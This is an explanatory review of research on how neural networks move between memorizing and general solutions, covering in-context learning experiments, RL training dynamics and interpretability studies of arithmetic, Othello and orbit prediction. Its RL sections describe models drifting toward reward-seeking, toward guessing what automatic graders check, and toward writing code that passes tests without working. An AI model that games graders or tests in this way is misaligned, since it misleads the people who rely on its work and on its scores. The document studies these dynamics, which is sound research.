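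Another experiment suggests that small improvements can help gradient descent reach a general solution. In ordinary inputs, the numbers of +1 and −1 labels differ a little by chance. If 55 of the 100 labels are +1, the answer is +1 with a probability of 55%, so a network gains slightly by guessing the majority label. Learning this crude rule raises w, which starts the growth of the copying circuit. When Nguyen and Reddy made every input contain exactly 50 labels of each kind, many runs never learned to copy, and the threshold rose greatly. Copying was easy to represent and scored perfectly, but it was hard to find without the small gain from the majority rule.

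### Why a general solution can disappear

Networks in several of these experiments learned the general solution and later lost it, an effect called **transient generalization**. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, the recall circuit keeps learning after copying appears, but very slowly, because few errors remain. If weight decay acts mainly on the copying circuit, it weakens that circuit as recall takes over. Copying persists when there is no weight decay on w.

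*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general account. It covers three tasks: line fitting, a labeling task like Nguyen and Reddy's, and a game with urns. Each urn holds balls of eight colors in its own proportions, and the network predicts the next ball from a series of earlier draws from the same urn.

They compared the network with two Bayesian predictors, which start with assumptions about which tasks are possible and update them with each observation. The memorizing predictor assumes the draws came from one of the training urns and calculates which one is the probable source. The generalizing predictor allows for any mixture of colors. It adds one imaginary ball of each of the 8 colors to the draws so far, so after 5 red balls in 16 draws it gives red a probability of (5 + 1) / (16 + 8), or 25%.

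Except in a narrow region between the two, the networks behaved very much like one predictor or the other. Wurgaft and colleagues describe a network's output as a mixture in which the memorizing predictor has weight p, with

ln(p / (1 − p)) = γT^(1−α)ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^κ − K_G^κ).

T is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average training loss is than the generalizing predictor's. K_M and K_G are the lengths of the memorizing and generalizing predictors, estimated by compressing their code and data. The constants α, γ and κ come from fitting the formula to the networks' behavior.

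This is like the comparison between Alice's routes and Beth's map. The memorizing predictor has to contain every training task, so K_M grows with the number of tasks, while K_G does not. Early in training, the difference in length matters most and favors the general solution. But the first term grows as training continues, and because the memorizing predictor nearly always has the lower training loss, the comparison eventually favors memorizing.

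As an invented example, suppose the first term is 0.1 times the square root of T and each stored task adds 1 to the second term. The two terms are then equal after a million steps with 100 tasks and after four million with 200. In practice the number of steps grows even faster with the number of tasks, because ΔL shrinks as the training tasks cover more of the possibilities. If the two predictors gave nearly the same answers, memorizing would bring almost no benefit, and the general solution could last through any realistic amount of training.

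The formula fits well with only three fitted constants in each setting, and fitting them did not require looking at the networks' weights. For line fitting, it explained an average of 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions across network sizes and input lengths. For the labeling task, average agreement was 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and for the urns the average rank correlation was 0.97.

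In the urn experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues also found that networks trained on many tasks still drifted slowly toward memorizing. This corrects the conclusion by Raventós and colleagues that, above the threshold, longer training only brings a network closer to the general solution. Such a threshold therefore depends partly on how long researchers train the network.

In these tasks, however, longer solutions also take longer to learn. A network that preferred short descriptions would behave much like one that learned short solutions faster, so the good fit does not show that length itself is the cause. Wurgaft and colleagues say a crucial limitation of their work is the simple link it assumes between a program's length and the difficulty of building it into a transformer. They also found that the penalty on length gets weaker in wider networks, which memorize more. If that holds at larger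 scales, bigger models would need more varied training to reach the same general solution.

### Two thresholds

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* that lack of time and lack of room can both matter in the same network. They trained a two-layer transformer to predict each next symbol in series produced by Markov chains, in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten symbols and its own table of probabilities.

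All the networks began by counting how often each symbol had appeared. What they learned next depended on the number of training chains:

- With fewer than about 94 chains, the network learned to recognize the chain and recall its table.
- With between 94 and roughly 7,000, it abruptly learned a general method, a form of induction head that counts what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol. With enough further training, it switched to recalling tables.
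- With more than about 7,000, it appeared to keep the general method indefinitely.

The limit is 94 because of how fast the network learns the general method relative to how fast it memorizes. Slowing the learning of the general method, without changing what the network could represent, roughly doubled the limit. Telling the network which chain it was seeing made memorizing faster and raised the limit tenfold.

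The limit near 7,000 probably comes from a lack of capacity. In a simplified model of the recall circuit, removing one layer from the part that turns a chain's identity into probabilities lowered the limit by a factor of ten. The general method lasted longer with more chains, and the researchers extrapolated from this trend to estimate that it would last indefinitely at about 7,000. By their formula, it lasts four times as long with 5,250 chains as with 3,500. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains that networks had memorized, put the limit at about 5,000.

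Gibson and colleagues therefore disagree with Wurgaft and colleagues about very long training. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, memorizing never becomes impossible but takes longer and longer to appear. An experiment of limited length cannot easily distinguish a very long wait from an endless one.

General predictions did not depend on one mechanism. When Gibson and colleagues prevented the network from looking up earlier occurrences, varied training still produced general predictions if the network was wide enough. The network then made them with the circuit that otherwise recalled stored tables.

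### Learning a rule instead of facts about words

All these experiments vary the number of tasks. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, varied other aspects of the training data as well and looked inside the networks to see whether they had learned an abstract rule. The rules are patterns of repetition. In "cat dog cat", the third word repeats the first, which is the ABA pattern. In "cat dog dog", it repeats the second, which is ABB. The network sees one example followed by two new words, such as "sun hat", and should answer "sun" under ABA and "hat" under ABB. (The real experiments used arbitrary tokens.)

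Good accuracy on new prompts does not show that a network represents the rule separately from the words. To test whether it does, Li and Webb recorded the network's internal activity at the third word of the example and averaged it over 1,000 ABA prompts and, separately, over 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same words. Then, in a new ABA prompt, they subtracted the ABA average from the activity at the third word in every layer and added the ABB average, leaving the words unchanged. If the network relies on a representation of the rule that doesn't depend on the words, it should now answer "hat" instead of "sun". The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the answer changes to the one the opposite rule requires.

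| What Li and Webb varied | Flip rate with less varied training | Flip rate with more varied training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of different prompts | near 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 |
| Size of the vocabulary | 5% with 100 tokens | close to 100% with 500 |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |
| Share of tokens that always play the same role | near 0% when all do | 98% when none do |

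Networks trained on 200 prompts memorized them and failed on new ones. With 100 tokens and two rules, networks answered new prompts correctly but rarely flipped, so they must have been using some other method. With ten rules, nearly all of them flipped. The ten rules were also longer patterns, such as ABABA and ABCBA, so the number of rules may not be the only cause.

The last row of the table shows a shortcut most clearly. In the extreme case, half the tokens appeared only as A in training and the other half only as B. A network could then learn that "cat" in third place always means ABA, without checking whether "cat" had appeared before. These networks scored almost perfectly on prompts like those in training, but the ones trained with 100 tokens failed when Li and Webb swapped the tokens' roles.

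Networks trained with a larger vocabulary passed this test even when every token had played only one role in training. The shortcut fit all their training data too, but it requires a separate fact about each token, while the rule stays the same however many tokens there are. The argument from description length predicts this result. Passing this test is also better evidence that a network has learned the rule than a high score on new prompts, because the test breaks a pattern that held throughout training.

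Li and Webb then tested whether the effect depends on the design of transformers. They removed three features that seemed useful for abstract rules, one at a time. Flip rates stayed at 100% in two cases and fell to about 90% in the third. A plain multilayer perceptron without attention reached 100% in all five runs, although it needed about 40,000 training steps to reach its best accuracy, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. Its flip rate fell in the same way when tokens predicted roles. In a second task, the network had to match names to descriptions, such as answering "Bob" with "tall" after seeing "Alice friendly Bob tall". The results were similar.

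The network's design may matter more when the input is long. The prompts in the main experiments had only five tokens. In the experiments by Kirsch and colleagues, the network had to learn from 99 images. An older type of network with less working memory scored only 25% on digits there, and the size of a network's memory predicted success better than its number of weights did.

Network size also mattered. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a network of 86 million weights had a flip rate of 0% when it first became accurate, while one of half a million weights had a rate of 96%. The large network developed the rule only after about 6.5 times as much training. Li and Webb suggest that the small network lacked room for the statistical method and had to learn the rule directly.

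Continued training thus moved these networks from specific facts toward a general rule, as in grokking, but it had the opposite effect in the urn and Markov chain experiments. This is probably because specific knowledge helps more in some tasks than in others. Storing which urns exist improves a network's predictions about the training urns, so training keeps favoring it. Storing facts about tokens doesn't improve predictions once a network has learned the ABA rule, because the rule always gives the right answer. Diverse training should therefore produce a lasting general solution most reliably where a general method can be exactly right, as in arithmetic or logic. In medicine or law, where knowledge of particular cases improves the answers, training should keep favoring storage of those cases.

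### One family at a time

The solutions in these experiments generalize only within one family of tasks. A network that has learned ridge regression from 30,000 lists of numbers can fit a new list, but it can't play the urn game. All 30,000 tasks could also be counted as one task, linear regression, in which case the network has learned a single skill. We therefore can't infer from the thresholds how many real-world domains a system would need to train on.

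Diversity within a family of tasks can mean more than the number of tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) measures variety differently in transformers trained on linear functions. As variety increased, the transformers went from a solution that worked only for the kinds of functions in training to one that also worked for functions outside that range, though these were still linear. Kirsch and colleagues tested the largest shift, from images of digits to images of clothing, but comparing a new image with labeled ones could work for both.

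Premise 3 is about training one network on many families at once. The experiments described here trained a separate network for each family, so they don't show whether a network trained on many families would learn a bundle of heuristics, a library of shared parts or a general procedure.

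## Why would training strengthen a strategy that works across many tasks?

A network that trains on many families of tasks might develop a shared strategy even if it isn't biased toward short descriptions. Training strengthens a shared strategy on every task where that strategy helps, but strengthens a specialized rule only on the rule's own task. Researchers have developed this idea mainly for reinforcement learning.

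In **reinforcement learning** (RL), a model attempts tasks, each attempt gets a score called a reward, and training makes the kinds of output that scored well more likely. Developers use RL to improve language models at tasks such as programming. They call each kind of task, together with its scoring rule, an environment.

### Pooled practice

Suppose a model trains in 50 environments (the numbers here are invented). It can handle each one with a local rule that works only there, or with a strategy that works in all of them. When practice in one environment strengthens the shared strategy, a tenth of the effect carries over to each of the others. After one round of practice in every environment, the strategy has gained 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 updates in each, compared with the one update it would have gained from practice in that environment alone.

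The shared strategy may be harder to learn at first. If it learns at a fraction k of the local rule's speed, and a fraction c of each update carries over, then with n environments it learns faster than the local rule when

k(1 + c(n − 1)) > 1.

For k = 1/4 and c = 1/10, this requires more than 31 environments. If only a hundredth of each update carries over, it requires more than 301, and if nothing carries over, no number is enough.

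Training time is limited, so adding environments usually leaves less for each. If a fixed amount of training is split evenly across 50 environments, each local rule gets one fiftieth of the practice. The table shows how much each method is strengthened per environment, as a percentage of how much a local rule would be strengthened if it received all the training.

| Environments | Local rule | Shared strategy |
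| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 25% |
| 10 | 10% | 4.8% |
| 31 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 50 | 2% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2.5% |

The shared strategy is learned less as variety increases, but it never falls below 2.5%, while the local rules eventually get almost no practice. So with a fixed training budget, variety can make the shared strategy dominant without making it good. To make it good, total training has to increase too.

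### A race between two skills

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 LessWrong post, develops this idea into a mathematical model. Its example is reward-seeking, which means reasoning about how to get a high reward and then acting on the answer. An AI could score well without reward-seeking, in the extreme case by memorizing good actions for every training environment. But researchers have already seen such reasoning emerge during training, and the post examines when to expect it.

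In each environment, the model reasons about reward with probability p and otherwise relies on local habits. Its expected reward is

R = p × s + (1 − p) × l,

where s is its average reward when it seeks reward and l is its average when it doesn't. The difference s − l is the skill gap. The equations for training resemble the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, which in its classic form is

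dp/dt = p(1 − p)(s − l).

Suppose s is 0.6 and l is 0.4. When p is 1%, it grows at a rate of only about 0.002, compared with 0.05 when p is 50%. A rare habit therefore spreads very slowly at first, even if it works better. When p is 1%, the model still uses its local habits in 99% of its attempts, and in the post's setup each skill improves faster the more often the model uses it. If l catches up with s before reward-seeking becomes common, reward-seeking loses its advantage and stops spreading.

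In a single environment, reward-seeking can outcompete the local skill in two ways. It may score better from the start, provided the local skill doesn't improve too quickly, or it may start without an advantage but improve quickly enough to gain one soon.

With many identical environments, the equations stay the same except that each kind of learning speeds up according to how well it transfers. If reward-seeking transfers well and local skills hardly transfer, there is a **critical diversity**, the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking beats local skills. This number is higher when reward-seeking is rarer before training, and each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the number by about the same factor.

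The post also describes simulations in which the environments differ from one another. Each environment is a point in a space, and transfer between two environments depends on the distance between them. With up to 10,000 environments in three arrangements, critical diversity depended on the starting probability in much the same way. The numbers of environments mean little in themselves, because the author rescaled the distances to keep those numbers manageable.

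The author acknowledges that several of the assumptions are unrealistic. One is that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help the model when it reasons about reward. Another is that transfers add up without limit, as in the case of the 50 environments. In real training, a fiftieth environment that closely resembles the first 49 would probably strengthen a shared strategy very little, so a simple count of environments overstates the effect.

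One reader of the post suggested that the model also needs a penalty for each skill. The reader thought this would favor a habit that generalizes well, because the network could then avoid the penalties for many separate skills. But if reward-seeking works only by drawing on the local skill in each environment, the network would do better to develop the local skill. The same problem applies to planning in chess, which relies on judgments about positions.

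### Measuring how habits spread

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a more formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a model's trait more or less common, and the researchers verified it across different models and RL methods. They argue that such measurements give researchers a common way to test explanations of why traits spread. So far, those explanations have been mostly qualitative.

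The mathematics of traits does not depend on the example of reward-seeking. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that any measurable trait follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. Let s now be a score for how strongly an output shows the trait, and let ω be the factor by which a training step changes that output's probability. The average level T of the trait then changes by

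ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs].

The first term, the covariance, is positive when training tends to raise the probability of outputs that have the trait. The second term measures changes in the score itself and is zero for traits that anyone can recognize in the output.

Suppose a model works backward from the goal in 20% of its answers, and a training step makes those answers 1.2 times as likely on average. Their share rises to 24%, so the covariance is 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04. With a fixed mix of tasks, this is the average of the changes on each task, so a strategy can spread even if it makes performance worse on some of them. For example, working backward might gain six percentage points on 40 tasks and lose four on ten others, which averages to a gain of four points.

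Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, which could be wrong, and the reward depended only on whether the model answered correctly. They then measured how much wrong suggestions swayed the model on 512 other questions. The equation closely tracked how this influence changed during training, even though the reward did not measure it.

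The Price equation holds for any training step, so this success does not show that training strengthens general strategies. To forecast with the equation, one has to know in advance which outputs training will make more likely. Soubki and colleagues trained the model on only one kind of arithmetic problem, so their results give no evidence of how a habit spreads from one field to another.

### Which shared strategy?

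The shared habit in these equations need not be reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* notes that the same reasoning covers any pattern of thought that helps in a large enough part of training. That includes working backward from a goal or checking a result before handing it in. In the discussion of *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting*, one participant argued that because RL rewards outcomes, it strengthens whatever reasoning is good at achieving them. Such reasoning would be close to the general procedure in premise 3. Another participant replied that developers can also make the reward depend on how the model achieved the outcome.

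Reward-seeking has an advantage over other habits because it fits every environment, as long as the model can work out what earns reward and isn't penalized for the extra thinking. A habit like working backward from a goal doesn't help when a memorized answer is just as good. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that suit training about equally well, so the equations don't determine which of them training would favor.

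Suppose a model learns programming, accounting and law from automatic graders. It could become better at solving problems, or better at guessing what graders check. Practice in all three fields would improve either strategy, and either would earn high scores, but only the first would much help someone who needs a bridge designed and has no grader. A general strategy that succeeds in training may therefore not satisfy premise 4, that the procedure works in domains the training left out.

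Pooled practice also strengthens parts of a strategy. One reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic generalizes well across environments without being reward-seeking. In the 50-environment example, a skill that helps in 30 environments would be learned 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9 times as fast as one that helps in only one. Training could build up dozens of such skills without producing a master process to coordinate them, so this argument is at least as good a reason to expect a collection of shared skills as to expect a general procedure.

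The reward also cannot strengthen a strategy that the model never tries, as *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* emphasizes. In the Price equation, a trait that appears in no output has zero covariance with reward. General strategies must therefore come from earlier training on text or appear by chance while the model attempts tasks. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* also studies the starting point of RL and describes the resulting dynamics as "rich-get-richer".

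It is also unclear what counts as one strategy. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, recommends describing language models by the patterns that training selects, meaning computations inside the model that influence its actions. Checking a proof and checking a delivery address might use the same computation, or two different ones that we both call "checking". If they are separate, practice at one need not strengthen the other. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, objects that theories of selection among circuits (groups of connected parts that do a job together) give very different predictions depending on what counts as a circuit.

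The argument therefore depends on c, the share of each update that carries over, and c is large only if environments share structure that the network represents in a common form. Measurements of transfer in large models are a better guide to the size of c than these equations. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described the pessimistic case to the podcaster Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. In that case, AI might become extremely good at everything people put into an environment but never generalize much beyond that. Millidge thought this unlikely because RL already produces some generalization.

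### When tasks conflict

What a network learns from one task can also hurt its performance on another. For each task, the gradient lists the changes to the weights that would improve the score fastest. Two gradients conflict when the sum of the products of their matching entries is negative. Suppose a network has two weights, the gradient for task A is (3, 1) and the gradient for task B is (−2, 1). The sum is 3 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = −5, so the gradients conflict.

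Training on both tasks moves the weights along the average, (0.5, 1). For a small step, the gain on task A is proportional to 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2.5, compared with 10 if training followed task A's own gradient. For task B, the gain is −2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 0 instead of 5. The updates from the two tasks reinforce each other only on the second weight, which both tasks change in the same direction.

In 2020 Tianhe Yu and colleagues proposed gradient surgery, which removes the part of each task's gradient that points against the other's. Here it changes the two gradients to (1, 2) and (−0.5, 1.5), which average to (0.25, 1.75). Task A still gains 2.5, and task B now gains 1.25. But the tasks still share the first weight, and they need different values for it.

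When tasks conflict, a network that can tell them apart may build separate circuits for them. For example, someone who drives in both Britain and France has to keep left in Britain and right in France. Driving in the middle would be dangerous, but road signs make it easy to tell which side to use. The driver therefore learns two habits and a way to switch between them, while steering and braking the same way in both countries.

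*Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds*, a 2026 post about training in which the tasks or goals change over time, describes three possible results:

- If the tasks have a lot in common, the network learns one mechanism that works for all of them.
- If they conflict but are easy to tell apart, it learns specialists and a router, a small mechanism that detects the kind of task and passes it to the right specialist.
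- If they conflict and are hard to tell apart, each phase of training partly overwrites the last. The post calls this strategy churn.

Real systems probably combine all three, with some nested inside others. For example, a router might send all programming tasks to one specialist, which might use a single general method for finding errors.

The post gives inoculation prompting as an example of removing a conflict. Suppose developers train a model to be helpful, but its programming environment also rewards code that passes the tests without working properly. The model may then learn to behave differently when programming than it does elsewhere. If the prompt openly asks for code that only has to pass the given tests, writing such code is consistent with being helpful, and the model has less reason to learn separate behaviors. Whether training produces specialists can depend on both the tasks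 and how developers describe them.

Routers may be difficult to learn. A commenter on the post pointed out that if a network trains first only on task A and then only on task B, it never has to choose between specialists. Training rewards a router only when the two tasks overlap or alternate repeatedly. Even engineers who build systems out of specialists have struggled with how to choose between them. Ring and Schaul addressed this problem in *Q-error as a Selection Mechanism in Modular Reinforcement-Learning Systems* by having every module estimate its own error on the current input.

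The same commenter described an experiment with line-fitting tasks like those Raventós and colleagues used, except that the set of training tasks kept changing. Some transformers repeatedly replaced their memorized tasks with the latest ones. Others learned a general method of regression that worked for both past and future tasks. Transformers were more likely to keep replacing memorized tasks when the set changed slowly, presumably because each set lasted long enough to be worth memorizing. Varied training may therefore be less likely to produce general methods if developers present one subject at a time.

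Specialists may be very easy to produce once a model has trained on a large amount of text. According to *Neural Thickets* (2026), experts at many different tasks are densely packed around such a model's weights. The paper's training method makes random changes to the weights, keeps the versions that score well on a task, and combines their predictions. Later training could therefore often improve a score by finding a nearby specialist, without developing a general strategy. But a specialist that differs only slightly from the original model still shares nearly all of its weights with the other specialists, so it is far less isolated than an entry in a bundle of heuristics.

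## What do researchers find inside trained models?

A model could give the same answers using a bundle of heuristics, a library of shared parts or a general procedure. Researchers can't distinguish these from test scores alone, so they also study the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes between input and output.

Researchers often begin with a **probe**, a small classifier that they train to read some fact, such as the position of a game piece, from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations. In **activation patching**, they record the activations of one part of the network on one input, insert them while the network processes a different input, and check whether the output changes as expected. In **ablation**, they set a part's activations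 to zero or to their average and see what the network can no longer do.

### How language models do arithmetic

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four open language models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in a single step, without written working. The models were Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, all old by current standards.

The researchers looked for the parts of the model that matter by replacing their activations with those from another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If replacing a part's activations makes the original answer, 158, less likely and 38 more likely, that part helps produce the answer. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the minus sign to the last position in the prompt, and multilayer perceptrons in the second half of the network then produce the answer. For each operation, the model needs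 only about 200 neurons in each of these 16 layers, or roughly 1.5% of each layer's neurons.

Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range a more likely answer. It only has to detect roughly how far apart the two numbers are, not subtract them exactly.

A simplified version of 226 − 68 shows how such rules can add up to an exact answer. Suppose three neurons each give one point to every answer they favor:

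- The neuron just described favors 150 to 180.
- Another responds when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 8, and favors answers ending in 8. Now 158, 168 and 178 have two points each.
- A third responds to the remainders after division by 3, which are 1 for 226 and 2 for 68. It favors answers with a remainder of 2, and only 158 gets all three points.

(The last two neurons are invented.) In the real model, many neurons contribute, and each raises the score of the correct answer only a little.

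Nikankin and colleagues could sort 91% of the important neurons into types of heuristic. When they ablated all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the prompts where that heuristic applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy fell much further when they ablated neurons from several heuristics that applied to the same prompt. In Pythia, ablating 25 neurons per layer was enough to bring it close to zero. Across saved copies from Pythia's training, the same mechanism developed gradually, with no sign of a sudden replacement like the one in grokking.

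Nikankin and colleagues call the result a "bag of heuristics", but its parts are shared more than those of a bundle, as defined here, would be. There are about 500,000 ways to add two whole numbers without exceeding 1,000, and the model uses about 3,200 neurons for addition, so each rule must apply to many sums. About 55% of the neurons that matter for one operation also matter for another. Still, the researchers found nothing like the column method taught in school. These models read any number up to a limit (1,000 in Llama3-8B) as a single symbol, which hides the digits that the column method needs, so a model that reads digits separately might work differently.

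In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the answer, while a parallel path works out that 6 + 9 ends in 5, and together they give 95. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) cites the estimate as a sign that the model lacks a unified method of addition. But the path for the last digit is exact, and Lindsey and colleagues found that the model also used it outside explicit sums, for example to work out the year of a journal volume. This reuse is what we would expect if the model had a library of shared parts.

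The same researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same internal features (patterns of activity that stand for a concept) represented smallness and oppositeness in all three languages, and separate features selected the language of the answer. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. However, the method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

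### Turning words into variables

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found evidence of an abstract procedure in Llama3-70B, which they report in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave the model the ABA and ABB patterns that Li and Webb later used with small networks. Each prompt contained two complete examples and an unfinished one, such as "cat dog cat", "sun hat sun" and "pen cup". The model got 95% right, even though the words were random and associations between them couldn't help.

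It does this in three stages, each with its own attention heads:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the words within an example. At the end of "cat dog cat" they record that the word repeats the first one, and their output contains little about cats.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads look back at the ends of the examples and predict that the next word will play the same role.
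3. In later layers, retrieval heads find the word that has this role in the unfinished example, which is "pen".

To test the first stage, Yang and colleagues compared prompts such as "cat dog cat" (ABA) and "dog cat cat" (ABB). Both end in "cat", which repeats the first word in the ABA prompt and the second in the ABB prompt. When they patched activations at this final word from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt, the model's answer shifted from "pen" toward "cup", as it should if the activations carry the word's role and not the word itself. Ablating the most important heads of any of the three kinds quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Other heads in the same layers had this effect only when the researchers removed almost all of them.

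The symbolic induction heads are mostly not the ordinary induction heads that continue a repeated sequence of words. The scores used to identify the two kinds of head had a correlation of only 0.13. The symbolic induction scores correlated much more strongly, at 0.82, with the scores for heads that carry "function vectors", compact summaries of the task in a prompt. Yang and colleagues calculated both the symbolic induction and function vector scores on the ABA and ABB puzzles, so the correlation can't show whether the model uses the same heads for many tasks.

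The variables are also not perfectly abstract, because the heads' output keeps some information about the particular words. Li and Webb found three heads with the same main properties in the first layer of their own small transformer, so the mechanism doesn't require a very large model. In both cases, the network has a procedure that works for arbitrary words, but only for a narrow kind of puzzle.

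### A game board and a thousand local rules

In Othello, players take turns placing pieces on a 64-square board. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another piece of the player's, and the trapped pieces then change sides. OthelloGPT is a transformer with 25 million weights that researchers trained on lists of random legal moves. They never gave it the rules or a picture of the board, yet its first choice of move is illegal only about once in 10,000 moves.

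*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which probes read the whole board from OthelloGPT's activations with over 99% accuracy. Simple probes worked only when they looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. When researchers edited the activations to represent a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on that board. This shows that OthelloGPT uses its model of the board, which the theorems about world models cannot show.

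*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, describes how the network computes the board and the legal moves with many rules that each cover a small area. For example, if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs". This rule gives the wrong result when B4 or C4 belongs to the player whose turn it is, and later layers have to correct the mistake.

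Other neurons detect patterns that make a move legal. There are 1,036 such patterns, one for each combination of a square, a direction and a number of trapped pieces that fits on the board. For 75% of them, the report found a neuron in the later layers that detects, almost without error, either that pattern alone or a group of patterns that includes it and permits the same move. The rule fits in one sentence, but the network apparently stores it separately for each part of the board. According to the report, the network most likely has only independent heuristics, though the evidence doesn't rule out a short algorithm alongside them.

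Singh and colleagues automated the search and found that short lists of conditions describe 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer fairly well. They then ablated the neurons for one pattern at a time and measured the effect on moves to the 48 squares outside the center. The move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made it legal, compared with 0.8% where a different pattern did. The neurons matter, but the probability usually stayed above that threshold, so other mechanisms must contribute. They also mention circuits that carry information about who owns each piece from one turn to the next across the whole board, which don't fit the description of local rules.

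In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained on Othello uses the board when it learns something new. They gave boards random labels of 0 or 1, trained networks on small sets of labeled games, and checked whether different orders of moves that lead to the same board got the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer that had already learned Othello scored 0.70 and an untrained one scored 0.71. When they trained networks to output the full board, the networks often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the true board. The original training had apparently taught them only as much about the board as they needed to predict those moves.

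In the same experiments, however, the transformer that had learned Othello scored 95.6% at saying which color had more pieces, while the one trained from scratch scored 75.4%. What the network had learned about the board therefore helped it answer a new question, at least when the answers followed a pattern.

### Orbits without gravity

In a similar test, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet and used a program to search for a formula that fit those predictions.

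By Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of one of the masses. The same procedure found Newton's law every time when applied to a simple method that had access to the true positions, velocities and masses.

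The researchers also tested three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model orbits from five solar systems, with ten known forces per system, and asked it to estimate the rest. Most of the estimates were poor. However, the researchers didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that part of the failure came from how the data were presented. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network began with unrelated representations even for neighboring bins. It never learned an accurate map of space, and without one it could hardly calculate distances. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

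The network then learned different things depending on how many past positions it had access to. The table shows how well probes could read two kinds of quantity from the network's activations.

| Past positions visible | R² for gravitational force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network apparently did what Johannes Kepler did: it fitted an ellipse to the whole path and continued the curve. With two, it had too little of the path for that. For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

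next position = 2 × current position − previous position + a(Δt)²,

where a is the acceleration toward the sun, so two positions and the force are enough.

The ellipse method works for every orbit in the training data, so it is not a bundle of heuristics. It also made more accurate long-range predictions than the force method. But it wouldn't work for a planet pulled by two stars, which doesn't move in an ellipse. Both studies trained their networks only on orbits, and that task didn't reward learning the more general law. The studies show that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee deep understanding, but they provide little evidence about training on orbits, pendulums and falling stones together, which would be closer to premise 3.

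### The same idea in several pieces

Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw practically identical pictures of a skull but have very different internals. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and outputs a color, so running it on every point draws the picture. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred such networks over generations by choosing their favorites from 15 pictures at a time. Kumar and colleagues then trained a second network with the same layout to draw the same skull, using gradient descent from random starting weights.

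Each neuron's activity also forms a picture, so we can see how the networks build the skull. In the bred network, the symmetry between left and right appears early, and later layers add features to both sides at once. Changing a single weight can open or close the mouth while the rest still looks like a skull. In the trained network, the two halves match only at the end, and changing any weight distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call this kind of representation fractured, because it stores one idea in several unconnected pieces, and entangled, because the pieces interfere with one another.

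The researchers suspect that the order of learning caused the difference. The ancestors of the bred skull image were symmetric long before they looked like a face. Language models, by contrast, are trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, so they may develop a separate, cruder arithmetic for use in calculus.

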